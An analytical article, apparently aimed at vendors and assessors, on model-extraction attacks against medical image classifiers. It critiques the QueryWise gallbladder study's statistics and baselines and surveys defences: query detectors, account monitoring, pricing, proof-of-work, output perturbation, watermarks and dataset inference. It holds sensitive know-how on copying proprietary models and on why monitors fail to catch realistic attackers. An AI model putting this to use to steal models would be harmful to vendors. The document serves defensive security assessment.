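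The first term falls as the student gives more probability to the target's label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The superscript $(\tau)$ means the probabilities are first softened by raising each to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling them to add up to one. Raj and colleagues set $\tau = 1.5$, which turns 96%, 3% and 1% into 87%, 9% and 4%, so the less likely classes have more influence. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the target's label has a weight of 60% and the anchor's probabilities have a weight of 40%.

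For an unqueried image there is no label from the target, so the student learns from the teacher's probabilities $p_t$ and the anchor's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unqueried}} = \mathbb{1}\big(\max p_a > \rho\big)\,\tau^2\Big[(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s^{(\tau)},p_t^{(\tau)}\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_s^{(\tau)},p_a^{(\tau)}\big)\Big].$$

The image counts only if the anchor gives some class a probability above $\rho = 0.95$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the teacher and the anchor have equal influence. The total loss sums the two losses over a batch, typically of 16 queried and 112 unqueried images.

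After each batch, the teacher's weights $\theta_t$ move a thousandth of the way towards the student's weights $\theta_s$:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_t + 0.001\,\theta_s.$$

At that rate, the anchor's original weights still make up half of the teacher after about 690 batches, or two and a half passes through the queried images. The teacher can therefore correct the anchor's mistakes gradually, while the fixed anchor keeps the student and teacher from drifting away together.

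The target's labels may also be unbalanced. Raj and colleagues correct for this with logit adjustment, which in its standard form adds the logarithm of each class's share of the labels to the student's score for that class during training. If 60% of the labels are "malignant" and 10% are "normal", the adjustments are −0.51 and −2.30. The student learns to score "normal" more highly to offset the larger penalty, and it still does so when the adjustment is removed for testing.

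### What the copies achieved

The gallbladder test set contains 122 images. According to *Gallbladder Cancer Ultrasound (GBCU) Dataset* (2022), 31 are normal, 49 benign and 42 malignant. The published percentages convert to whole numbers of images, which are easier to compare. ResNet50 and Inception-v3 are older convolutional networks, while ViT and DeiT are transformers.

| Model | Correct class, of 122 | Malignant images found, of 42 | Non-malignant images cleared, of 80 | Fidelity |
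|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 110 (90.16%) | 39 | 72 | |
| ResNet50, random queries | 81 (66.39%) | 26 | 68 | 71.31% |
| ResNet50, random queries and QueryWise | 87 (71.31%) | 34 | 64 | 74.59% |
| ResNet50, k-center queries | 87 (71.31%) | 30 | 70 | 68.85% |
| ResNet50, k-center queries and QueryWise | 89 (72.95%) | 34 | 63 | 80.33% |
| Inception-v3, random queries | 85 (69.67%) | 35 | 57 | 71.31% |
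| Inception-v3, random queries and QueryWise | 86 (70.49%) | 31 | 59 | 72.13% |
| ViT, random queries | 76 (62.30%) | 28 | 65 | 67.21% |
| ViT, random queries and QueryWise | 80 (65.57%) | 29 | 61 | 72.13% |
| DeiT, random queries | 87 (71.31%) | 33 | 65 | 74.59% |
| DeiT, random queries and QueryWise | 94 (77.05%) | 38 | 61 | 77.05% |

QueryWise raised accuracy and fidelity in all five comparisons. FixMatch, the simpler semi-supervised method, didn't help. A ResNet50 trained with it classified 80 images correctly, one fewer than with random queries alone.

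The best copy found almost as many cancers as the target but raised more than twice as many false alarms, 19 against 8. If these rates held in a hospital that used each model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had cancer, the copy would find about 45 of the cancers and the target about 46. The copy would wrongly flag about 226 patients, compared with 95 for the target, and each of them might need a CT scan or a biopsy. A hospital that wanted to stop paying for the product would have to weigh the extra false alarms against the licence fee.

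The lung results are worse for QueryWise. The percentages fit a test set of 476 images.

| ResNet50 copy | Correct, of 476 | COVID-19, of 157 | Pneumonia, of 87 | Healthy, of 232 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, for comparison | 428 (89.91%) | 131 (83.43%) | 83 | 214 | |
| Random queries | 314 (65.97%) | 63 (40.13%) | 65 | 186 | 70.59% |
| K-center queries | 312 (65.55%) | 90 (57.32%) | 60 | 162 | 68.49% |
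| Random queries and QueryWise | 304 (63.87%) | 52 (33.12%) | 63 | 189 | 71.22% |

The QueryWise copy missed 105 of the 157 COVID-19 images, 11 more than the copy made with random queries alone. Raj and colleagues describe its accuracy as close to the others' and note that it has the best fidelity. The fidelity gain is three images out of 476. A clinic would care more about missed cases, and the k-center copy clearly missed the fewest of the three, although its overall accuracy is almost the same as the random-query copy's.

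The 95% rule is a likely cause. An anchor that recognises only 40% of COVID-19 images will seldom be confident about that disease, so few COVID-19 images enter the second stage correctly labelled, and some may enter it labelled "healthy". Logit adjustment can't correct this because it applies only to queried images. An assessor who uses QueryWise should count how many unqueried images of each class pass the threshold, and lower the threshold for any class with almost none.

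The evidence for QueryWise is firmer on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs whose 10,000 test images leave a margin of error below one percentage point. There, the method raised the accuracy of a random-query copy from 65.89% to 73.07%. It made almost no difference for handwritten digits (80.55% before and 80.00% after) or for 200 species of birds (14.74% before and 14.67% after).

### The comparison with radiologists

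Raj and colleagues present their best copy's score of 77.05%, above a radiologist's 70%, as a significant achievement. The radiologists' figures come from *Surpassing the Human Accuracy* (2022) by Basu, Gupta and colleagues, who built the image dataset and asked two experts to classify the test images.

In the QueryWise paper, the radiologists' accuracy is for three classes, while their specificity (the share of non-malignant images cleared) and sensitivity (the share of malignant images found) are for the question "malignant or not?" This is why radiologist A's accuracy of 70.0% is lower than both the specificity of 87.3% and the sensitivity of 70.7%. On a two-way question, accuracy always lies between the other two figures. Basu and colleagues give both kinds of accuracy, and on the two-way question radiologist A scored 81.6% and radiologist B 78.4%.

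Adding up the counts in the table gives the copies' scores on the same question.

| | Three classes | Malignant or not |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| Radiologist A | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| Radiologist B | 68.3% | 78.4% |
| DeiT, random queries | 71.3% | 80.3% |
| DeiT, random queries and QueryWise | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50, k-center queries | 71.3% | 82.0% |

The advantage over radiologist A disappears. Most of it came from telling normal gallbladders from benign disease, which matters less to a patient than a missed cancer. The copy with the best two-way score didn't use QueryWise. Of the five comparisons, QueryWise improved the two-way score in two and lowered it in three, usually because the copies found more cancers but raised more false alarms.

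The radiologists were also at a disadvantage because they judged single still images with no other information about the patient. In a clinic, they would know the patient's history and could move the probe for a better view. So even if the copy clearly outperformed them on this test, that wouldn't show that it could replace them.

### How much 122 images can show

The best copy classified 94 of the 122 images correctly. For small samples, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simple margin of error used for the hospital's 300 scans. With $p$ the measured accuracy, $n$ the number of images and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

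$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 94 out of 122, this gives an interval of 69% to 84%. Radiologist A's 70.0% has an interval of 61% to 77%, so the two intervals overlap widely. (The radiologists' percentages fit 120 images better than 122, so each radiologist may have left two images unanswered.) The copy detected 38 of the 42 cancers, which gives an interval of 78% to 96%.

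Overlapping intervals don't settle whether one copy is more accurate than another, because both classified the same images. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the images that one model got right and the other got wrong. With DeiT, QueryWise classified seven more images correctly than random queries alone. If only QueryWise was right on seven images and only random querying was right on none, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance 1.6% of the time. If the counts were 15 and eight, the figure would be 21%. The result passes the usual 5% threshold only if random querying alone was right on no more than one image, which is unlikely for two networks trained separately. Raj and colleagues don't publish the answers image by image, so nobody else can run the test. An assessor should save each model's answer for every image.

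These calculations treat the 122 images as independent, and they aren't. The whole dataset has 1,255 images from 218 patients, about 5.8 per patient. At that rate the test set covers about 21 patients, of whom seven or eight have cancer. A model that misreads one image of a tumour will often misread the next image of the same tumour. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample to

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r},$$

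where $m$ is the number of images per patient and $r$ measures how alike a patient's results are, from 0 to 1. If $r$ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the 122 images are worth about 36 independent ones, and the interval for the best copy widens to between 61% and 88%.

Other work on the same data suggests this is realistic. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning of Image Representations from Ultrasound Videos* (Basu, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that an ordinary ResNet50 trained on expert labels scored 78.7% at classifying these 122 images as malignant or not. The same kind of network averaged 86.7% when the researchers split the whole dataset into ten parts and tested on each in turn, with a standard deviation of seven percentage points between parts. A different choice of test patients could therefore change a score by more than QueryWise did.

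The 77.05% is also the highest of 11 results, including FixMatch's, and choosing the highest tends to favour results that benefited from luck. The five QueryWise copies averaged 71.5%. A real attacker would have to choose an architecture without seeing the test results.

### Where the query images came from

Raj and colleagues assume that the attacker's images and the target's training images come from different distributions. But based on the video paper's description of their source, the 64 videos are much closer to the training data than another hospital's scans would be. Both collections come from the same hospital, the Postgraduate Institute of Medical Education and Research in Chandigarh, India, and from the same model of ultrasound machine. The same research group assembled both, and one of its members, Chetan Arora, is also an author of QueryWise.

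The videos and the training images come from different patients, which rules out the most serious kind of overlap. The training images are also stills that radiologists chose to record, while many video frames show the gallbladder poorly or miss it. On balance, the videos fall between original and problem-domain data, nearer to original. In the photograph experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, moving from original to problem-domain images lowered fidelity by about six points at 5,000 queries, so an attacker with another hospital's scans might produce worse copies than QueryWise did.

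The small number of videos could bias the result in the other direction. At 29 frames per second, 15,800 frames are about nine minutes of video. Choosing 5,000 at random takes about one frame in three, so neighbouring queries are often a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical. The videos come from at most 64 patients, and possibly fewer. In slides on a later, larger version of the collection, IIT Delhi and PGIMER Chandigarh count 59 malignant videos from 41 patients.

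But frames far apart in an ultrasound video can look completely different, since the probe moves and a tumour may leave the picture. Basu and colleagues designed their training method around this. The 5,000 queries are therefore worth more than 64 scans but far fewer than 5,000. A hospital that submitted one scan from each of 5,000 patients would train its copy on much more varied images and might beat the published results. A few dozen patients were enough to reach 77%, which is also worrying for a vendor whose product accepts single frames.

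Raj and colleagues don't say whether they kept each video's frames together when they set aside the 500 frames for validation. If frames from one video fell on both sides of the split, the validation frames would be too easy and a poor guide to performance on new patients.

The videos are public only with restrictions. To get them, a researcher must sign the *Gallbladder Ultrasound Video Dataset License Agreement for Usage*, and the head of department must sign and stamp it. The agreement forbids commercial use, distribution or transmission of the data without prior written approval. As with MIMIC-CXR, researchers can run the attack on their own computers, but a start-up that sent the frames to a rival's server would break the agreement.

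### The missing baseline

Raj and colleagues compare their copies with other copies, with the target and with radiologists. They don't include an own-labels baseline, so their results can't show what an attacker gained by querying the target.

The two papers by the dataset's creators provide a substitute. They describe models trained on the 1,133 training images, with biopsy-confirmed labels, and tested on the same 122 images.

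| Model | Expert labels | Queries | Three classes | Malignant or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1,133 | 0 | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 1,133 | 0 | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| ResNet50, first trained on the unlabelled videos | 1,133 | 0 | | 87.7% |
| Best QueryWise copy | 0 | 5,000 | 77.0% | 81.1% |

The third model is the most informative. Before training on the expert labels, it learned from the same videos that the QueryWise attacker had. In this first stage, which needed no labels, the network learned to give similar descriptions to frames a fraction of a second apart and different descriptions to frames from other videos or from distant parts of the same video. After training on the labels, it beat every copy in the QueryWise paper on the two-way question without making any queries.

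This baseline overstates what most attackers could achieve with their own labels, because it uses labels from the target's training set and few attackers could obtain 1,133 biopsy-confirmed images. The start-up in the inventory has 600 labelled scans and the hospital has 300. To estimate how well they would do without querying the target, an assessor can train the baseline with 100, 300, 600 and 1,133 labels and plot its accuracy. The number of labels at which the baseline matches the copy's accuracy shows how many expert labels the 5,000 queries replaced.

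That number can be used in the cost comparison. Suppose the baseline matched the copy at 400 labels. At two readings per image and $3 per reading, those labels would cost $2,400, while 5,000 queries at $2 would cost $10,000. Paying the experts would be cheaper, even though querying looked $20,000 cheaper when each answer counted as much as an expert label. If gallbladder labels need biopsies that the attacker can't buy at any price, querying could still be the only practical option.

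### A checklist for extraction tests

In August 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues published recommendations for researchers on designing and reporting extraction attacks. Most are also useful to someone reading a vendor's or consultant's assessment. The first table applies the recommendations to the gallbladder test.

| Recommendation | Did the gallbladder test meet it? |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker knows about the data, outputs and architecture | Mostly. The description of the images as out-of-distribution is doubtful |
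| State the query budget and count validation queries in it | Yes. The 5,000 include 500 for validation |
| Check for overlap between the attacker's images and the target's training and test images | Partly. The datasets' creators kept the patients separate, but Raj and colleagues don't discuss the shared hospital |
| Disclose pretraining for every model | Partly. The student started from ImageNet weights. The paper doesn't discuss the target's pretraining |
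| If the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, use a different one | Mostly. Four architectures, though RadFormer itself contains a ResNet50 |
| Report accuracy and fidelity, with the target's accuracy | Yes |
| Leave a standard test set unchanged | Yes |
| Compare with attacks under the same threat model | Yes, with random queries, k-center and FixMatch |
| Measure what each part of the attack contributes | Barely. The only such test used CIFAR-10, and the paper leaves it out |
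| Report how results depend on the number of queries | No. Only 5,000 |
| Test against defences | Yes, three |
| Try the attack on a real service | No. The target ran locally |
| Report negative results | Yes. The lung results are in the supplement |
| Publish code and instructions | Partly |

The instructions that Raj and colleagues published with their code load RadFormer's parts from ResNet50 and BagNet files, so an outsider can tell that one of the copies shares an architecture with part of the target. The instructions still have a placeholder where the link to the lung classifier's weights should be. Anyone who obtains the datasets can repeat the gallbladder attack, but they would have to train a new target before repeating the lung attack.

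Raj and colleagues told the reviewers that removing the anchor from the attack significantly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, that removing the teacher had a smaller effect, and that logit adjustment gave mixed results. They gave no figures. The conference accepted the paper although two of its three senior reviewers recommended rejection.

The paper tests only one query budget, which is a more serious gap for an assessor. One reviewer asked how QueryWise would perform with far fewer than 5,000 queries, since the most specialised products have the fewest public images. The reply doesn't address this. A vendor considering a limit of 500 scans per customer can't learn from the paper whether it would help. Running the attack at 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 queries would answer that, and the smaller runs can reuse queries from the largest.

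The recommendations are general, so a medical assessment needs further checks.

| Medical check | Did the gallbladder test meet it? |
|---|---|
| Keep all of a patient's images in one group | Yes for the test set. Unclear for validation |
| Compare sensitivity at a fixed specificity | No |
| Test on patients from another hospital | No |
| Include an own-labels baseline | No |
| Give confidence intervals, and repeat the training | No. One figure per copy |

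#### Splitting by patient

An assessor needs separate groups of patients for querying, validation, the attacker's own labelled images and the final test. The assessor should assign patients to these groups before anyone extracts frames from a video or slices from a CT scan. If a patient returned for a second examination, both examinations belong in the same group. Confidence intervals should also treat the patient as the unit. The usual method is to draw patients at random with replacement, include all the images of each one drawn, recalculate the accuracy and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

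Repeating the training also matters because the same attack can produce a better or worse copy depending on its random starting point and on which frames it queries. Five runs with different random seeds would show whether a gain of seven images is typical.

#### Fixing the specificity

Any classifier can find more cancers if it is allowed more false alarms. With DeiT, QueryWise found 38 cancers instead of 33, but it cleared 61 non-malignant images instead of 65. The published figures don't show whether the method made a better copy or only made the copy more likely to answer "malignant".

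Although the target returned only hard labels, the copy produces probabilities, so an assessor can move its threshold. The fairest choice is the target's own specificity, here 90%:

1. On the validation patients, find the malignancy probability above which the copy flags 10% of non-malignant images.
2. Apply that threshold to the test patients.
3. Report the share of malignant images the copy flags, along with the specificity it actually reached.
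4. Do the same for the own-labels baseline.

A precise answer needs more cancers than this test set has. For a sensitivity near 90% with a margin of five percentage points, the number of independent malignant cases is about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138.$$

The entire gallbladder dataset has 47 patients with cancer. For a rare disease, an assessor may have to accept a wide interval and say so, or combine patients from several hospitals.

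#### Using another hospital's patients

The target, the copies and the test all depend on images from one hospital. A copy could have learned features of that hospital's scanner or of how its staff take pictures, which would raise its score on this test but not on images from other hospitals. The target could have the same weakness. *FocusMAE* (Basu, 2024) reports that the best image-based models, including RadFormer, reached only 84% on the group's own ultrasound videos. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 90.16% on stills, but it suggests that the target is less reliable on videos, even those from the same hospital.

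*Deep learning-based segmentation of gallbladder cancer on abdominal computed tomography scans* offers a better design. The researchers trained and validated tumour-outlining models on scans from 317 patients at one hospital, then tested them on scans from 29 later patients at that hospital and 85 patients at three others.

In an extraction test, the target, the copy and the own-labels baseline should all be run on the external patients' scans. Suppose the target falls from 90% to 80% at a new hospital while the copy stays at 77%. That hospital would lose little by switching to the copy, so the vendor's risk is higher than it appeared in the original test. If the copy falls to 60% and the target stays at 90%, the vendor has less to fear from that customer. If the attacker is a hospital whose scans the vendor can't obtain, the vendor should use scans from a customer with similar patients and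 equipment.

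## Choosing protections when the attacker has realistic images

If a test shows that a copy would be good enough to use, the vendor has to decide how to protect the classifier. Many published defences detect unusual queries or degrade the answers to them. These defences suit an outsider who sends holiday photographs to a chest X-ray classifier, but they are less suited to a paying hospital that sends its own patients' scans, or a competitor that can get similar scans from a hospital partner.

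A hospital's routine scans look the same in the vendor's records whether or not the hospital later trains a model on the vendor's predictions. A vendor should therefore check what a defence assumes about the attacker's queries before paying for it.

### Detecting unusual images

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues built a simple detector by training a new last layer on a network pretrained on ImageNet. The detector learned to separate the target model's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. A vendor would run it on each query before the target model answers. The table shows how well it separated an attacker's queries, which were new ImageNet photographs, from ordinary test images.

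| Target's task | Attacker's photographs flagged | Ordinary images let through |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| 200 species of birds | 93% | 93% |
| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 56% |

The filter did badly on the last task because the target's images look much like ImageNet photographs. If the attacker's images came from the same distribution as the target's training data, the filter would have nothing to detect and do no better than guessing. Atli and colleagues argued this but did not test it. Their argument applies to any detector that looks for images from outside the target's distribution.

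The result for retinal images provides limited reassurance because the blocked attack was weak. The copy made with ImageNet photographs was 53.5% accurate, compared with 71.1% for the target. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is also a problem in a clinic, because a hospital that submits 25,000 scans a year would have 250 wrongly flagged while patients wait for their results.

Later detectors analyse all of an account's queries together instead of single images. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) keeps snapshots of the target from different stages of its training and runs every query through all of them. If five successive snapshots label a scan benign, malignant, malignant, malignant and malignant, the scan counts as easy because its label settled at the second snapshot. If the label had kept changing until the fifth, the scan would count as hard. Unrelated photographs and synthetic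 images are mostly hard, so an account that sends them has a different mix of easy and hard queries from an ordinary user's.

With 11 snapshots and 100 queries per account, this method detected every simulated attack on two sets of small photographs and wrongly flagged 0.02% of honest accounts. It requires 11 model runs per query, although they can run in parallel. However, the method is designed for attackers with few or no ordinary images, and a hospital's scans would have much the same mix as any other customer's. The main tests also drew the honest users' images from the target's own test set, whereas a real hospital with an older scanner might send many hard images and look like an attacker.

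Newer papers disagree about whether to keep assuming that attackers lack realistic images. *D-ADD* (2025) still assumes that malicious users have little or no original data. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption increasingly unreliable and proposes a defence that does not need it. *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarks, also notes that malicious users' queries are hard to identify in practice.

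### Monitoring groups of accounts

An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts so that none stands out. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this with a million real chatbot messages. In each simulated attack, 50 accounts shared about 1,640 queries a week, and each sent no more than a typical user. Methods that judged accounts individually caught at most 1% of these attacks. A method that looked for groups of accounts moving towards the same topics caught simple attacks in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

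The attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. When a few honest accounts ran a standard set of test questions, the monitor flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged real extraction.

Khilar also proves a limit that applies directly to hospitals. Let $\pi$ be the probability that, in a given week, some honest group sends queries that follow the same pattern as the attacker's. If a monitor raises false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, then

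$$\text{share of attacks caught} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\pi = 20\%$, the monitor can catch at most 5% of attacks. Honest hospitals send routine scans every week, so $\pi$ is close to 1 when a hospital copies a classifier using only routine scans. The monitor would then catch that hospital about as rarely as it flags an innocent customer.

Monitoring is more useful when the attacker does something that ordinary care doesn't require. A vendor that hosts its own model can compare the number of scans with the number of patients the hospital normally sees, and look for old examination dates. It can also compare incoming images with fingerprints of public datasets, which might expose a competitor that uses public scans because it has too few of its own. All these signs can have innocent explanations, such as a hospital testing a software update on old cases, so a vendor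 should call the customer before suspending the account. If the software runs offline in the clinic, the vendor can't make any of these checks.

### Returning less detail

Returning only labels gives a vendor more protection when the classifier has many classes. In the experiments by Atli and colleagues, hiding the probabilities cut the accuracy of a copied 200-class bird classifier from 54.8% to 18.0%. For a five-class retinopathy classifier, the copy's accuracy fell only from 59.3% to 54.7%. Many medical products answer a yes-or-no question, so their probabilities contain even less information to hide.

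Those attackers used unrelated photographs, but for an attacker with plenty of relevant images, hard labels can be nearly as useful as scores. The gallbladder copies were made using hard labels alone. Hiding scores still blocks methods that depend on tiny changes in the output, such as superpixel queries.

Restricting the software's output seriously affects honest users when they need the score, as tuberculosis programmes do, or when a doctor uses a heatmap to check where the software found a problem. Rounding the score to a whole number would keep most of its clinical value. Removing the score makes sense only if customers don't use it.

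### Limiting and pricing queries

A query limit has to be high enough to cover the customer's patients. If a hospital takes 25,000 X-rays a year, an annual limit of 30,000 leaves room for a busy year, but it also lets the hospital collect 25,000 training labels from those X-rays. The limit would stop the hospital from also submitting most of its 75,000 archived scans that year, so it would slow the extraction but not prevent it.

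Limits work better against a competitor that has no patients to treat. A vendor can cap free trials at 100 scans and supply its own test images for longer demonstrations. Neither measure inconveniences honest buyers much, because 100 scans are enough to judge whether a product suits a clinic.

A vendor can also set a price at which copying the model saves the attacker no money. If the attacker would otherwise pay two experts $3 each to read a scan, querying stops being cheaper at $6 per scan, ignoring fixed costs. The vendor could include the hospital's expected number of patients in the licence and charge more than $6 for each additional scan. For a CT scan that takes ten minutes to label, with two readings at $25 each, the price would have to exceed $50. The vendor should bill for extra scans instead of refusing them, because one may be for an emergency patient.

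Atli and colleagues suggest another pricing method, in which online services charge customers in advance for more than 100,000 queries. This would make opening many false accounts too expensive, but they point out that it would also shut out honest users who can't afford it. They also note that limiting the rate of queries only slows an attack.

### Charging in computing time

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, propose making users pay with computation instead of money. Their defence sets each user a puzzle before releasing the answer:

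1. The vendor trains many models on separate parts of its training data, and these models vote on each query. A close vote means that the answer reveals more about the training data, so the query has a higher cost.
2. The vendor adds up the user's costs and compares the total with what an honest user would reach after the same number of queries.
3. The user's computer must find a suffix for a given text so that the text's hash, a short code calculated from it, begins with $k$ zeros in binary. This takes about $2^k$ attempts on average, but the vendor can check the solution in one step.
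4. The further the user's total is above normal, the larger $k$ becomes.

The table shows the effect on queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Attacker with synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
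| Attacker with original data, using MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The attacker with original data made the best copy, and the protection delayed it by only 31 seconds. The puzzles can't distinguish this attacker from an honest user because both send images on which the voting models agree. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that such data is valuable but note that an attacker may be unable to collect it.

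The puzzles could also delay results for patients at a hospital with many unusual scans, because the voting models are more likely to disagree about such scans. The defence leaves the answers unchanged, so it could suit a public website where anyone can upload a picture of a mole, but it offers almost no protection against a hospital that tries to copy the model.

### Altering the answers

Some defences change the target's output so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. Raj and colleagues tested three of them on the gallbladder classifier. Maximum Angular Deviation (MAD) distorts the probabilities to turn the copy's training as far as possible from its original direction. Gradient Redirection (GRAD²) steers the training in a direction the vendor chooses. Adaptive Misinformation (AM) gives misleading answers only for images that look unfamiliar.

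These defences need to calculate gradients, which the full RadFormer model doesn't allow, so the researchers used a simplified version. The table gives accuracy on the same 122 test images.

| Model | No defence | MAD | AM | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
| Copy, random queries | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Copy, uncertainty selection | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
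| Copy, k-center queries | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

No defence lowered the accuracy of every copy. With MAD, the target misclassified 11 more images, while the copy made with random queries classified four more correctly and ended up only two images behind the target. AM did best. With it, the target classified one fewer image correctly and two of the copies classified 16 and 11 fewer, but the k-center copy classified three more.

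Differences of three or four images could easily be chance, and Raj and colleagues report only one result for each combination. The target also classified 11 fewer images correctly, which is less likely to be chance. At that rate, a clinic would get about 90 more wrong answers for every 1,000 images.

Altering the answers is especially hard to justify for a product that returns only labels. A defence that changes the probabilities but not the top class gives the attacker the same labels as before, while one that changes the top class may give a doctor a wrong diagnosis. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where the attacker saw only labels, three defences that alter probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy from 84.67% to between 84.02% and 84.28%, which is within the margin of error.

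#### What regulators require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, in line with its intended use. Any remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. A defence that protects the vendor's sales doesn't benefit the patient, so the vendor would struggle to justify even a few extra missed cancers. In the United States, a device sold through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) route needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Adding a defence that changes diagnoses would probably require one.

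Neither set of rules explicitly bans altered answers. A vendor could in principle build the alteration into the product before its clinical tests and report the lower accuracy, but it would be selling a worse product. Altering answers only for suspicious accounts would be no easier to justify, because patients at a wrongly suspected hospital would receive false results.

#### A defence that keeps the product accurate

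Cheng and colleagues propose a defence that fits these rules more easily. They replace the target with three networks of different designs and average their probabilities. During training, each network learns to imitate the original target on ordinary images while making its answers hard for a simulated attacker to learn from. Every user gets the same answer to the same image, so a vendor could test and certify the three networks as one product.

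On CIFAR-10, this defence lowered the accuracy of a copy trained only on the product's predicted labels from 84.67% to 71.04%, while the product's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.91% to 95.46%. The attack used synthetic images and 8 million queries. Cheng and colleagues report that when attackers had real images similar to the training data, their method often beat other defences by more than five percentage points. All their tests used handwritten digits or small photographs, not medical images.

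This defence is also likely to be less effective when the attacker is a hospital with ordinary scans. If the product labels those scans correctly, the labels are good training data, however the defence treats other images. A defence can hide the extra information in the probabilities, but the attacker can still train on the correct labels.

### Proving that a copy is stolen

A vendor that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it happened, usually with a watermark. The vendor trains its classifier to give preset wrong answers to a few secret images, then sends those images to a suspected copy. If the copy gives the same wrong answers, it probably came from the vendor's model.

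Extraction can remove a watermark even if the attacker doesn't try to. The copy learns only from the images the attacker sends, and a hospital's routine scans are unlikely to resemble the secret images used to check for the watermark. *DeepTracer* (2025) and *T2S* both propose watermarks designed to survive extraction. With *DeepTracer*, a vendor needs only hard labels from the suspect model and treats it as stolen if it gives the preset answer for at least 20% of the secret images. *DeepTracer* was tested on everyday photographs.

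Two watermarks from 2026 were designed for medical images, but they address other kinds of theft. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects software that outlines organs or tumours. Its mark slightly shifts the probabilities for specially altered images without moving the outline, and a separate analysis turns the shift into a readable QR code. Verification typically succeeded more than 95% of the time, and watermarking reduced the performance of the segmentation model SAM by less than 1%. The method targets a thief who takes the model and modifies it, not one who trains a new model on its answers. The check also fails if the suspect model returns only the final outline.

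*X-Mark* (2026) marks the images in a medical dataset so that its owner can later test whether a classifier was trained on them. This would help a hospital whose scans someone used without permission, but it wouldn't help a vendor against a customer who queries the product with their own scans, because the marked images never leave the vendor.

#### Dataset inference

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) use the training data as evidence of copying instead of a watermark. A classifier usually places its training images further from the boundaries between classes than it places new images, and a copy inherits some of this pattern. The vendor measures this distance by adding increasing noise to an image until the suspect model's prediction changes. The vendor then tests whether images from its private training set need more noise than public images do.

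Maini and colleagues could identify most kinds of stolen model with over 99% confidence by revealing only 50 private images. The method was weakest against copies trained on the target's labels or on synthetic images. For a label-trained copy of a classifier with 100 classes, ten private images gave a p-value of about 0.1, too weak to support an accusation. Checking 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries to the suspect model, which may be more than the extraction needed.

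A more serious problem for medicine is that the test can wrongly identify a competitor's independently trained model as stolen. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and trained a model independently on each. Dataset inference still classified one model as stolen from the other's owner, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. Using more private images strengthened the false positive.

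Two companies in the same field could easily be in this position if they bought scans from the same hospital. The tiny p-value shows only that the suspect treats the vendor's training images differently from the public ones, not why it does so. Szyller and colleagues also found that a thief could train a copy to evade the test, though this lowered the copy's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

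The vendor would also have to send patients' private scans to the suspect's model, which privacy law or the vendor's contract with the hospital that supplied them may forbid. No test of ownership works if the vendor can't query the copy. A competitor has to sell its product, but a hospital can use a copy internally for years without the vendor knowing it exists.

### Contracts and trade secrets

A licence that forbids training on the product's answers is most useful against hospitals and established companies, which the vendor can identify and sue. It needs exceptions for patients' records and for honest evaluations. For example, when a hospital compares two products, the first vendor's contract could let it publish the overall results but not share that product's answer for each scan with the second vendor. That would block the most likely way for a start-up with a hospital partner to copy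 the product.

Trade-secret law protects the vendor less without such a contract. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) lets people study and test a product they lawfully hold unless they have a legal duty not to, which a licence that forbids copying can create. The vendor must also have taken reasonable steps to keep its model secret, and written restrictions and access controls help show that it did.

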